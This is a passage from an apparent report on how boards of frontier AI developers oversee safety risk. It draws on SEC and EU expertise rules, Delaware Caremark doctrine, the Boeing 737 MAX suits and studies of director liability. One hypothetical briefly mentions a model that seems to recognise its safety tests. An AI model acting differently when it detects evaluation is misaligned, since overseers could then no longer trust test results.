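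The worry about recruitment is more convincing. The SEC pointed out that its proposal did not require companies to hire an expert, but the number of accountants on audit committees rose after Sarbanes-Oxley under a rule that did not strictly require them either. A cybersecurity rule would have applied to nearly all of about 8,000 public companies at once. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so scarcity is a weaker objection in their case. The argument that expertise does not matter to every investor is also weaker, because the safety of its models is central to an AI developer's business.

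Several opponents proposed disclosing other information, such as the outside experts a board uses, the training its directors receive or how often they meet the head of information security. Investors would learn more about what a board does from these disclosures than from the identification of one director as an expert, and companies would find it harder to comply by making one token appointment.

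### Laws that require the whole board to learn

European lawmakers require every board member to know something about cybersecurity, whereas the SEC's approach was to ask companies whether they have an expert. The EU's *NIS 2 directive* (2022) applies to organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how it carries them out, and national law must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for violations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability for board members. Some countries hold senior bankers individually accountable in a similar way.

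The same article requires board members to take training. Under the European Union's final text, they should learn enough to identify risks and to "assess cybersecurity risk-management practices" and their effect on the organisation's services. Identifying risks takes technical literacy, but assessing how well managers deal with them takes something closer to working technical knowledge. At least on paper, then, a one-day introduction to the subject would not satisfy the directive.

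DORA, an EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial companies, also requires board members to "actively keep up to date" so that they can understand and assess technology risks (Article 5, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*). They must take regular training that matches the risks their company faces. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* explains that boards must also approve and review the company's policy on outside technology suppliers and set up channels for reporting problems to the board. A duty to keep learning suits AI even better than banking, since a course on model testing can be out of date within a year.

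New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) set a more flexible requirement for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it regulates. Section 500.4 of its cybersecurity rule, amended in 2023, requires a board to have "sufficient understanding of cybersecurity-related matters" to oversee the company's management of the risk. According to NYDFS, a board can use advisers to meet this standard. The section also requires the head of information security to report to the board on the main risks, the overall effectiveness of the company's defences, serious incidents and plans to fix serious weaknesses. The head of information security must also tell the board or senior officers promptly about important new problems.

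Two financial trade groups, SIFMA and BPI (2023), had supported strong governance but objected that the proposals in an earlier draft would blur the line between a board's oversight and managers' daily work. The objection has some force, because directors who start making technical decisions can no longer judge them independently. But understanding a report well enough to question it is part of overseeing managers, and does not require doing their job.

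In interviews, auditors described disputes that never reach the board. New York's guaranteed reports could also help with this problem, but they come from an employee of the company, who may hesitate to criticize colleagues.

All these laws rely on the word "sufficient", and none sets an examination or lists the facts a director must know. A company may therefore be able to comply by keeping attendance lists. Germany's experience with bank directors suggests that regulators will rarely challenge a board over such a general standard. The threat of liability under NIS2 may encourage directors to take their training more seriously, or only to document it more carefully. DORA has applied only since January 2025, so there has been little time to see whether trained boards prevent more failures.

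### Measuring AI expertise on boards

Researchers who want to know whether AI experts improve board oversight must first decide which directors qualify. The SEC defines a financial expert by five attributes, but there is no similar definition for an AI expert. Companies' skills matrices and directors' job histories are the easiest sources of information about expertise, but both are unreliable.

In February 2026, the European Banking Authority and the EU's securities regulator opened a consultation on new suitability guidelines for directors of banks and investment firms (EBA, 2026). The draft would expect directors to know more about digital risks, including AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6* (2026). These guidelines cover companies that mostly use AI rather than develop it, so they are likely to emphasize different knowledge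 from what a developer's safety committee needs.

Hau and Thum's scoring of bank directors offers a better model than a single label. They asked separately whether a director had worked in a bank, had traded or invested in financial markets, had done so in America, and had done so since 1990, because knowledge of markets goes out of date. A similar score for AI could separate experience of building models from experience of testing them, and count only the past few years. It could also record whether a director had worked for the company, which brings useful knowledge but may weaken independence.

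Even a good score would be hard to use with so few companies. Hau and Thum studied 25 banks and could not tell which of their six kinds of finance experience mattered most, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers. Researchers could study many more ordinary companies, but the results would mostly concern how profitably those companies use AI. A director who helps a retailer predict demand may well raise its profits without being able to judge whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid.

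Good financial results can hide a growing danger, as they did before the financial crisis at large American banks with many financial experts on their boards. A study that links AI experts on a board to a developer's rising valuation would therefore show little about safety. More useful measures would be whether the committee asked for missing tests, whether it delayed a release when the evidence was poor, and whether outside evaluators later found dangers it had overlooked.

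## What Delaware courts require directors to know and monitor

Delaware courts ask whether directors made an honest effort to learn about the most serious risks of their company's technology and acted on what they learned. They do not test whether directors understand the technology itself, so a director who knows little about AI can satisfy the law if the board has arranged to hear about those risks and responds to what it hears.

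### Care, loyalty and suits on the company's behalf

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Directors breach it only through gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness. The duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly in the company's interests. It forbids self-dealing and bad faith, such as knowingly neglecting their duties.

The difference matters because Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Such exculpation clauses are routine, according to Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank.

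If an AI developer's charter has an exculpation clause, a director who skims a report on a model's hacking ability, misses the warning in it and votes for release pays no damages, even if a court finds gross negligence. But a director could be liable for knowing that nobody tells the board about dangerous abilities and deciding not to ask because the answer might delay a launch.

Poor oversight harms the company, so the claim against the directors belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Because directors rarely choose to sue themselves, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit instead. As the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2021) explained in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the shareholder must usually show that the board cannot judge the claim impartially. Shareholders usually do this by showing that a majority of directors face a substantial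 likelihood of liability. They must support this with specific facts at the start of the case, which is why most oversight suits end at that stage. If a suit succeeds, the money goes to the company, not to the people its products hurt.

### How the oversight duty developed

The modern duty to monitor comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health care company. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for failing to monitor their company, but only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable reporting system. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

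In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit on behalf of the bank AmSouth, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two ways directors can be liable. They can fail to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it, including the warnings ("red flags") it produces. In both cases, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The court treated this as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so exculpation does not protect them.

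Citigroup shareholders tried to hold the bank's directors liable for failing to monitor its business risks, but the Court of Chancery rejected the claim in 2009. It reasoned that judges can almost never tell in hindsight whether directors evaluated a risk properly, and that allowing such claims would invite courts to second-guess ordinary business decisions.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. An ice cream maker had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. According to the complaint, its board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports, but the directors heard only favourable news. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety, even though nobody had shown that the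 directors ignored a particular warning. The court called food safety "mission critical" and said that the board had to oversee such a risk more rigorously.

Later that year, in *Clovis*, the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to a drug company whose board had failed to monitor compliance with the drug regulator's rules for its main product. The court also said that directors may judge the risks of a business plan for themselves but have much less freedom over compliance with the law.

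A committee that exists only on paper gives directors little legal protection. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which a vehicle parts maker's audit committee received warnings from auditors for years and failed to act. The court refused to accept the outward signs of oversight as a defence.

The *SolarWinds* case (2022) showed that the duty falls far short of a general duty to prevent disasters. Hackers had tampered with the company's software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including several federal agencies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit against the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The lower court reasoned that where no law sets a standard, a board's choice of how much to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders is a business decision. It added that even gross negligence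 would not have made the directors liable.

In 2023, a case about sexual misconduct and workplace culture at McDonald's extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company. They must monitor their own areas and pass serious warnings up to the board. A second ruling in the same litigation gave directors more protection, because courts presume that a board's response to a warning is an honest business decision, even if it works badly.

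Delaware's rule for officers could discourage managers at an AI developer from settling disputes over tests before the board hears of them, as managers often do with accounting disputes. A head of safety who deliberately hid a model's failure on an important test from the board might now be personally liable.

### The first Boeing suit

Boeing is the fullest example of both ways directors can lose. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Zurn's account rests on the shareholders' allegations, which were never tested at trial.

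The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to tilt the plane upwards. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was tilting too far. The software relied on one sensor of a kind that often failed. A false reading could make it repeatedly push down the nose of a plane in normal flight. Boeing's engineers calculated that this could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but their safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four.

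Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. The directors asked about engine options, the schedule and penalties in customers' contracts. According to three people who were present, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. In late 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the plane's new flight-control software, MCAS, left it vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A director with working technical knowledge might have asked the same question, but only after learning that the software existed.

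The board had no regular way of learning such things. None of its five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but focused on finance and production, and it never discussed the MAX's safety between the start of the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. An internal body reviewed employees' safety concerns but had no channel to the directors. The board therefore never heard from the manager at the MAX factory who wrote in 2018 that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

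Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to the directors about the first crash, and told them the fleet was safe. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. Muilenburg called the article false, and no director pressed him on it. The aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with this, but managers did not brief the board on the danger.

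The Boeing board's first call about the crash was optional for directors. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, 13 days before the second plane crashed, it decided to put off any investigation of its own.

Zurn ruled that the shareholders had a case on both grounds. The board had no committee for aircraft safety, no regular discussion of it and no requirement that managers report on it. The directors replied that they had visited factories and followed the regulator's certification of the plane. Zurn answered that they had done so to track production and revenue, and that meeting a regulator's minimum requirements does not prove that a board monitors safety. The claim that the directors ignored a warning was unusual because newspapers had reported the crash and its suspected cause, so the directors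 did not need an internal system to learn of them.

The shareholders also had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith, and the directors' own statements helped the shareholders do so. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. He reminded another director, David Calhoun, that board meetings at Medtronic, where both had been directors, had begun with product safety. Calhoun later falsely told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. Zurn concluded that Calhoun, at least, knew what the board should have been doing.

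Zurn noted that many of Boeing's directors were political insiders or executives with financial expertise, but she faulted them for failing to ask about safety or require reports on it, not for lacking engineering knowledge. Better-qualified directors would have faced the same claim if they had been equally passive.

### What the settlement required

The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) cites a lead plaintiff's claim that this was Delaware's largest settlement of an oversight case. The directors' insurers paid the full settlement, which was a little over 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crashes had cost Boeing.

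In the transcript of the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), a shareholder who objected to the settlement argued that even modest personal payments by directors would deter others. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the $550 million in insurance exceeded the personal wealth of the most likely defendants, and that insisting on personal payments would have prevented any settlement. The lawyer also thought it would have been very difficult to prove at trial that the board's failures before the first crash amounted to bad faith.

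Boeing's promise to keep at least three directors with a background in aviation, engineering or product safety was not very demanding. Candidates could qualify through knowledge, experience or expertise. The plaintiffs' lawyer said Boeing would already have two such directors, so it needed only one more. PropertyCasualty360's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021) reported that the company had a year to appoint that person. Members of the board's safety committee had to be independent and, where possible, have relevant experience.

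Other terms required Boeing's chief engineer and its chief aerospace safety officer to make sure that the safety committee received reports at least twice a year on employees' complaints and important communications with the regulator. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser, also lists a five-year ombudsperson programme for employees with safety concerns.

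Delaware law did not require expert directors before the Boeing settlement, which binds only that company. A court or regulator could copy the settlement, since it combines expertise with guaranteed reports. But its loose wording would suit AI poorly, because past jobs in that field are an unreliable guide to what a director knows.

### The second Boeing suit

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, slightly injuring eight people. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, but in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case, describing a very different board (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

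The new safety committee consisted of independent directors with extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. It met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Reports covered inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, lost tools, debris left in planes and poor record-keeping.

The shareholders argued that these reports were warnings and listed them over 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn disagreed because many of the reports described ordinary business risks and others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Treating them all as red flags would punish directors for doing what the law requires.

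One of the reports shows how forgiving this standard is. Workers had sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. Managers told the board that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn still found no red flag, because managers were analysing the causes and training workers. An expert director might reasonably have demanded more after two years without progress, but the law did not require it.

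The contrast between the two suits does not prove that expertise protected the directors. Zurn relied on the board's regular attention to safety and on its reports, and a less qualified board with the same procedures might have won too. The new procedures also did not prevent another serious manufacturing failure.

### What directors need not understand

Directors breach the oversight duty by acting in bad faith, not by being ignorant. Matera writes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors need not master machine learning but should understand where the company uses AI to manage its risks and why this matters. Meson likewise describes the standard as procedural rather than technical. Stanford Law School frames the question as whether the board made sure it would hear about a risk, not whether it understood the risk.

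Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. Matera cautions that this reliance must be informed and that directors should reconsider it from time to time. Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a new model cannot carry out a dangerous cyberattack. A safety committee can normally rely on this report. But if the evaluator adds that it had only two days for the work, or that the model seemed to recognise the tests, a committee that asks no further questions has a weaker defence.

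A director needs some knowledge to see why those details matter, but technical literacy is probably enough. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advises boards to invest in education about AI because overseeing it takes a shared basic fluency. This advice is meant to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and no Delaware court has made such training a condition of good faith.

Sincere ignorance can protect directors under *Caremark*, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning that they fail to recognise. It does not protect directors who choose to remain ignorant by refusing to set up a reporting system. But a board that receives long technical reports every quarter and honestly misunderstands them has probably met its duty. Requiring directors to understand what they read would therefore take a different rule.

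### Whether expertise increases a director's exposure

A director with technical expertise can recognise warnings that other directors miss, and this could make bad faith easier to allege against that director. For example, if a report shows that a model failed every attempt at a hacking task, a director who used to test models may notice that the testers withheld tools any real attacker would have. If that director says nothing and the others approve the release because they trust the report, a shareholder could plausibly accuse the expert of ignoring a known problem, but would have a much weaker case against the other directors.

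The first Boeing ruling gives this worry some support. Zurn counted Collins and Calhoun's experience on Medtronic's better-run board against them, treating it as evidence that Boeing's directors knew how a board should oversee safety. The second ruling is more reassuring, because Zurn applied the ordinary test to a board whose safety committee was full of experts and did not suggest holding them to a higher standard.

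The distinction in *Citigroup* should also protect experts. A director who understands a lawful risk, weighs it honestly and gets it wrong has made a business decision. The danger for an expert is staying silent, which they can avoid by raising the problem and making sure the minutes record it. The other directors then know about it too and must decide what to do.

Under an SEC safe harbour, a director does not take on extra liability merely because the company has named them a financial expert. The SEC's abandoned proposal on cybersecurity experts offered similar protection. A safe harbour for AI experts could make recruitment easier by removing the legal risk of being named as one. These directors would still face the risk that their knowledge exposes them to liability under *Caremark*, which depends on what a director actually knew.

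### Dangers that break no law

According to Stanford Law School, almost all the companies closest to building self-improving AI are incorporated in Delaware, so these rulings apply to most frontier AI developers. A developer incorporated in another state is subject to that state's corporate law, and courts there may or may not follow these rulings.

The hardest question is whether the duty covers a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no law. *Marchand* and the first Boeing case both concerned physical products that regulators already oversaw. Stanford Law School notes that Delaware courts have not automatically treated software risks the same way, and that no court has yet decided whether the safety of self-improving AI is mission critical.

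The judge in *SolarWinds* knew of no Delaware case that had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, but could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith might justify it. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues that AI could present such a case because the harm could be so large. The paper also suggests that courts might treat a lawful risk as mission critical if a company depends heavily on the technology and if industry standards call for action.

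This prediction is reasonable, but it is a weak basis for expecting directors to be liable. The suit against SolarWinds failed even though cybersecurity was vital to the company, and the size of a disaster does not show what directors knew. The wording of Delaware's standard is also unsettled. Zurn's 2026 opinion quotes one decision under which a red flag can show that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and another that requires obvious violations of the law.

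Directors' liability would probably depend on how they failed. If directors of an AI developer never arranged to hear about dangerous abilities, shareholders could argue that they had neglected the central risk of the business, as in *Marchand*. If the directors received a careful report, debated it and approved a lawful release that later caused a catastrophe, a court would probably treat this as a business decision. The second board would have the better defence, even if it had done more harm and knowingly accepted a greater danger.

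Safety statutes narrow this gap by turning some business risks into legal ones. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report to the state on risks from models they use internally. Directors who know their company is breaking these rules cannot defend allowing it as a business judgment. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey, the Court of Chancery wrote that directors are disloyal to a company if they knowingly cause it to seek profit by breaking the law.

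A violation alone would not make the directors liable, because shareholders must still show bad faith. Stanford Law School expects a missed report under SB 53 to count as one fact among many. In its view, a board whose lawyers never mentioned the statute has governed badly, but a board that heard about it and did nothing has also acted in bad faith.

Safety frameworks can also provide evidence of what directors knew. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of hacking ability without extra safeguards. The board approves the framework, later learns that a new model has crossed the threshold, and allows its release without the safeguards. The directors could hardly claim that they did not understand why the result mattered. However, breaking a voluntary commitment does not by itself break the law, and directors can defend themselves more easily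 if the thresholds are vague.

Meson expects courts to use voluntary standards, especially the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, to judge how well companies govern AI. Stanford Law School more cautiously notes that boards may choose among reasonable systems, and that omitting a recommended control does not in itself prove a failure of oversight. This view fits better with the second Boeing ruling, in which Zurn gave directors wide freedom to decide how to respond to known problems.

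The Accord's safety committees will affect both kinds of claim. Once a company's committee meets regularly and receives reports, shareholders will struggle to argue that the company has no monitoring system. The reports will also make it harder for directors to deny that they knew of a particular danger. A committee that understands the reports will notice more warnings, and so will have to act more often.

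### Who could bring a suit

Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a public purpose alongside profit. This status gives directors more freedom to delay a dangerous release, since they can justify the delay by pointing to that purpose. It does less to hold them accountable for a release that goes wrong, because shareholders still bring the suits and outsiders harmed by a model cannot obtain compensation through a derivative suit.

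Shareholders also need evidence before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them demand company records, and Boeing's shareholders used it to obtain more than 44,100 documents. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) credits such demands with giving plaintiffs the specific facts that an oversight claim needs. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal advised boards to document their oversight of safety in records they can later show to shareholders.

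Delaware limited shareholders' access to company records in 2025. Minutes and committee charters could still show that a board never discussed safety, but if a court had denied them the directors' emails, Boeing's shareholders would have lost some of their best evidence of bad faith. Evidence of what directors privately understood matters even more in a suit over ignored warnings, and a developer with an active safety committee is more likely to face that kind of suit.

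Nobody had brought an oversight suit over self-improving AI when Stanford Law School published its analysis, written in December 2025 or later. Until a Delaware court rules on such a suit, the duties of AI developers' directors rest on analogies with earlier cases about an ice cream maker, an aircraft manufacturer and a company whose software was hacked.

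## Whether the threat of liability changed how boards monitor

Lawyers often assume that the threat of an oversight suit makes directors monitor their companies more carefully. That can only be true if directors have something to lose, or believe they do. They almost never lose their own money, so any effect probably comes from the time a suit takes and the embarrassment it causes, or from advisers who tell directors to act as if the danger were greater than it is.

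### How often oversight claims survive

Judges dismiss most oversight suits when the directors ask them to. Skadden's *Delaware Courts Examine Caremark After Marchand and Clovis* (2020) describes the 2019 rulings on the ice cream maker and the drug company as the first in more than two decades to let such a claim proceed.

Shareholders then did well for a short time. The Weinberg Center for Corporate Governance's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) reviews 21 published trial court rulings on motions to dismiss after *Marchand*. Claims survived in four of the nine rulings issued by August 2020 (44%) but in only one of the next 12 (8%), which was in the first Boeing suit. Some of this fall could be due to chance. If claims had been equally likely to survive throughout, at least four of the five successes would still have come in the first nine rulings about 8% of the time. The early successes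 may also have encouraged lawyers to bring weaker cases. The judge in *SolarWinds* wrote that *Caremark* claims had become much more common.

Oversight claims still occasionally survive motions to dismiss. The Court of Chancery let one proceed in September 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). It allowed another, over sexual misconduct, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). In August it dismissed the second Boeing suit.

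Directors may still avoid liability after a *Caremark* claim survives dismissal. The first trial of such a claim ended only in March 2026, after more than a decade of litigation over Blue Bell, the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win, although their testimony about how the company reported problems had raised doubts in court. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examined every Delaware decision on *Caremark* claims and concluded that courts rarely hold directors liable.

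### Who pays

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, asked how often outside directors of public companies pay damages or legal costs that neither the company nor an insurer covers. They argued that directors with good insurance face little risk of this outside a "perfect storm", in which investors have an unusually strong claim under securities law and the people most to blame also have the money to pay. Even then, the directors may pay nothing. Black and colleagues were disagreeing with some observers who predicted that such payments would become common, because investors had recently made outside directors at Enron and WorldCom pay part of the settlements themselves.

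*Outside Director Liability* concludes that directors who perform poorly mainly risk losing time and reputation. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a shorter version for finance readers, reports a similar pattern across countries with very different laws. When courts find directors liable or the directors settle, the company or its insurer nearly always pays.

This research predates *Marchand*, but the first Boeing settlement is consistent with it, since insurers paid the full amount. Directors' insurance typically stops covering someone once a court's final ruling finds that they acted dishonestly, which gives both sides a reason to settle before a verdict. Aneiros and Woody (2023) expected a growing number of *Caremark* claims to put more pressure on this insurance. Higher premiums could push companies to improve their oversight, but directors would bear little of the cost because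 the company usually pays the premiums.

The risk to reputation is harder to insure against. It could worry a respected AI scientist more than a retired executive, which might make the scientist more careful as a director or less willing to join a board.

### What boards did

If *Caremark* had made boards take legal compliance more seriously, more of them might have set up a committee for it. Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Board Compliance*, looked for such committees at 6,372 American public companies between 2004 and 2017. They counted any board committee with "compliance" in its name, including audit committees that had added the word. Only 4.85% of companies had one by 2017. A survey by the accounting firm PwC had put the figure at 20%, but most respondents worked in compliance, and companies that employ compliance staff are more likely to have a committee.

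Prosecution was one of the strongest predictors of whether a company had a compliance committee. If the published coefficients are ordinary log-odds, the odds of having one were about 2.3 times as high for a company that had settled with federal prosecutors, pleaded guilty or lost at trial in the previous three years. But only five of the 329 settlements and plea agreements that Armour and colleagues could read required a new compliance committee, though 29% created a post that reported directly to the board. Armour and colleagues suggest that these companies needed more oversight because they had agreed to do more compliance work.

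Prosecutions of other companies in the same industry made no clear difference to whether a company had a compliance committee. In the aircraft industry, prosecutors had acted against three of 24 companies, the highest rate of any industry, yet none of the 24 had a committee. If AI developers behave the same way, a scandal at one may do little to change the others' boards. Experience did spread between boards through shared directors. A company had about 1.6 times the odds of having a committee if one of its directors also sat on the board of another company that had one.

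Companies incorporated in Delaware were no more likely than others to have a compliance committee. This is weak evidence against *Caremark* as a cause. The margin of error is wide enough that Delaware companies' odds of having one could have been about a quarter higher, and courts in other states sometimes follow Delaware. The data also end two years before *Marchand*, so they can't show its effect. Having a compliance committee is also a poor measure of how well a board monitors compliance, because the committee can do very little, and a board without one can monitor compliance well through its audit committee.

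Armour and colleagues suggest that some boards avoid creating a compliance committee because investors might take it as a sign of trouble. The Accord largely removes that problem for the six companies that signed it, since they all promised a safety committee at the same time.

There is less evidence on what boards did after *Marchand*. Shiman writes that the apparently stricter duty has "reshaped boardroom practices" even though courts rarely enforce it. Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper report in *Recent Developments for Directors* that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a particular committee, such as the audit committee. Fear of liability may have contributed, but almost 75% of S&P 500 companies now describe AI as a material risk, so investors probably ask about it too. According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla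 and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. Adding AI to the duties of a busy audit committee also takes much less effort than setting up a new committee, and may do much less to change how the board monitors AI.

The evidence on direct supervision is clearer. In *Out of Site Out of Mind*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy studied companies that had to accept an outside monitor after wrongdoing. Violations were 18% to 25% lower while the monitor was there, but the improvement did not last afterward. Monitors tend to be assigned to companies with severe violations, which might have improved anyway, but that would not explain why the improvement did not last. For AI developers, this is an argument for permanent outside evaluators, whose work does not depend on directors' fear of a lawsuit.

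### Real monitoring or paperwork

Legal scholars disagree about what *Caremark* encourages directors to do. According to Armour and colleagues, Donald Langevoort's review of its first twenty years suggested that directors' incentives may conflict once wrongdoing has happened. If a safety committee suspected that a released model had helped criminals break into hospitals, an investigation could prevent further attacks, but it could also produce evidence for regulators and plaintiffs and so hurt the company's finances. Armour and colleagues also cite Mercer Bullard, who argued that a falling share price and the risk of criminal charges influence companies more than *Caremark* does.

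Shapira (2025), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, agrees that directors have strong reasons to stay ignorant, but thinks recent rulings weaken those reasons. Courts now treat ignorance of a company's most critical risks as possible evidence of bad faith, and they have given shareholders more access to internal documents. A board therefore needs regular reports to defend itself, even though those reports make it harder to claim ignorance. Shapira also argues that suits over ignored warnings discourage "cosmetic compliance", in which a company has a compliance programme that looks impressive but changes nothing.

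NYU's *When Does Caremark Have Teeth?* gives another reason to expect the threat of liability to have an effect. Managers who took part in wrongdoing may lose their jobs if an investigation exposes it, while directors usually have less to lose. A duty that puts the board in charge of investigations therefore gives control to people with less reason to hide the results.

These arguments are persuasive about whether information reaches the board, but less so about whether directors understand or use it. Judges cannot observe what directors were thinking, so they infer it from records such as minutes, agendas and committee charters. This gives boards a reason to produce good records whether or not they monitor well. For example, minutes could show that a committee spent an hour on a model's test results without showing whether anyone understood them.

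Private emails are harder to stage, but Delaware's 2025 limits on access to company records make them harder for shareholders to get, which weakens Shapira's argument.

### States that made derivative suits harder

Researchers have studied whether liability changes behaviour by looking at what happens when a state reduces it. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed universal demand laws, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Identifying Corporate Governance Effects* (2022). These laws require any shareholder who wants to bring a derivative suit to ask the board to sue first. Boards usually refuse, and judges tend to accept the refusal.

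The states adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can use the difference-in-differences method, with companies in states that had no such law at the time as the comparison group. If the threat of suits improves oversight, companies' conduct should worsen relative to the comparison group after their state adopts a law.

The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) describes research finding that companies became less likely to recall products once these laws were in place. The researchers suspected that managers who had less to fear from shareholders would be less willing to order costly recalls. But a company may recall fewer products because it makes safer ones or because it leaves dangerous ones on sale, and the number of recalls does not show which.

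Other studies link the laws to better behaviour. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2017) found that companies disclosed significantly more information after the laws passed. Directors and managers may have disclosed less before because anything they said could be used in a lawsuit. If so, a greater threat of liability could make AI developers less open about their models' failures.

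In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) question whether any of these studies tests the effect of liability. They found that universal demand laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative suits between 1996 and 2015. They also found no effect on aggressive accounting, executive pay, governance or voluntary disclosure, which contradicts Bourveau and colleagues.

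One reason is that derivative suits were rare in these states even before the laws. If 1% of companies face a derivative suit each year and a law halves that rate, the number of suits among 1,000 companies falls from ten to five a year. So small a change would be unlikely to greatly alter recalls or disclosure at the other companies, unless their directors feared suits far more than the risk justified.

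The comparison between states is also unreliable because it assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the laws. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), a summary of the same research, reports that this assumption did not hold and that the differing trends appear to explain any difference in derivative suits between the states.

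Chance may also explain some of the conflicting results, because researchers have used the same laws to study many different outcomes. If the laws had no effect and researchers tested 40 outcomes, about two would still appear significant by the usual 5% standard. Journals are more likely to publish those results than the others.

Donelson and colleagues' data also have a gap. They begin seven years after the first of these laws, so the study could have missed effects of the earliest ones. Still, a study of reduced liability needs to show that liability fell, and Donelson and colleagues have the better evidence on that point. Their result shows only that these laws are a poor way to test whether directors ignore liability.

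### Nevada's cut in directors' liability

Nevada changed liability more directly in 2001. Under its new law, directors and officers are by default liable for breaching their duties only if they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (2021), the change applied to every company incorporated in Nevada and needed no approval from shareholders. Companies therefore did not choose the protection, whereas careless companies might have adopted an optional clause and careful ones refused it.

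Donelson and Yust (2014) found in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* that Nevada companies lost value and performed worse after the change. Companies whose investors had little other protection lost the most value. Chief executives' pay also became less closely tied to performance, and companies restated their accounts because of errors more often.

The restatements are the most relevant result, because people who fear liability less may check the accounts less carefully. But the law protected officers as well as directors, so the errors may have increased because finance chiefs became careless, even if the boards' monitoring did not get worse.

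Eldar (2017) argues in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* that Donelson and Yust relied on limited data and misunderstood the law. Eldar also cites research by Litvak in which companies incorporated in Nevada had higher market values relative to their assets than those incorporated elsewhere. That comparison is weak evidence that lax law helps, because companies that choose Nevada may differ in other ways. Donelson and Yust avoid much of this problem by comparing Nevada companies before and after the law changed.

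A bigger concern is that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a year after Nevada changed its law. If Nevada companies already had weaker controls, the Act's stricter audits could have exposed more old errors at those companies even without the state's change.

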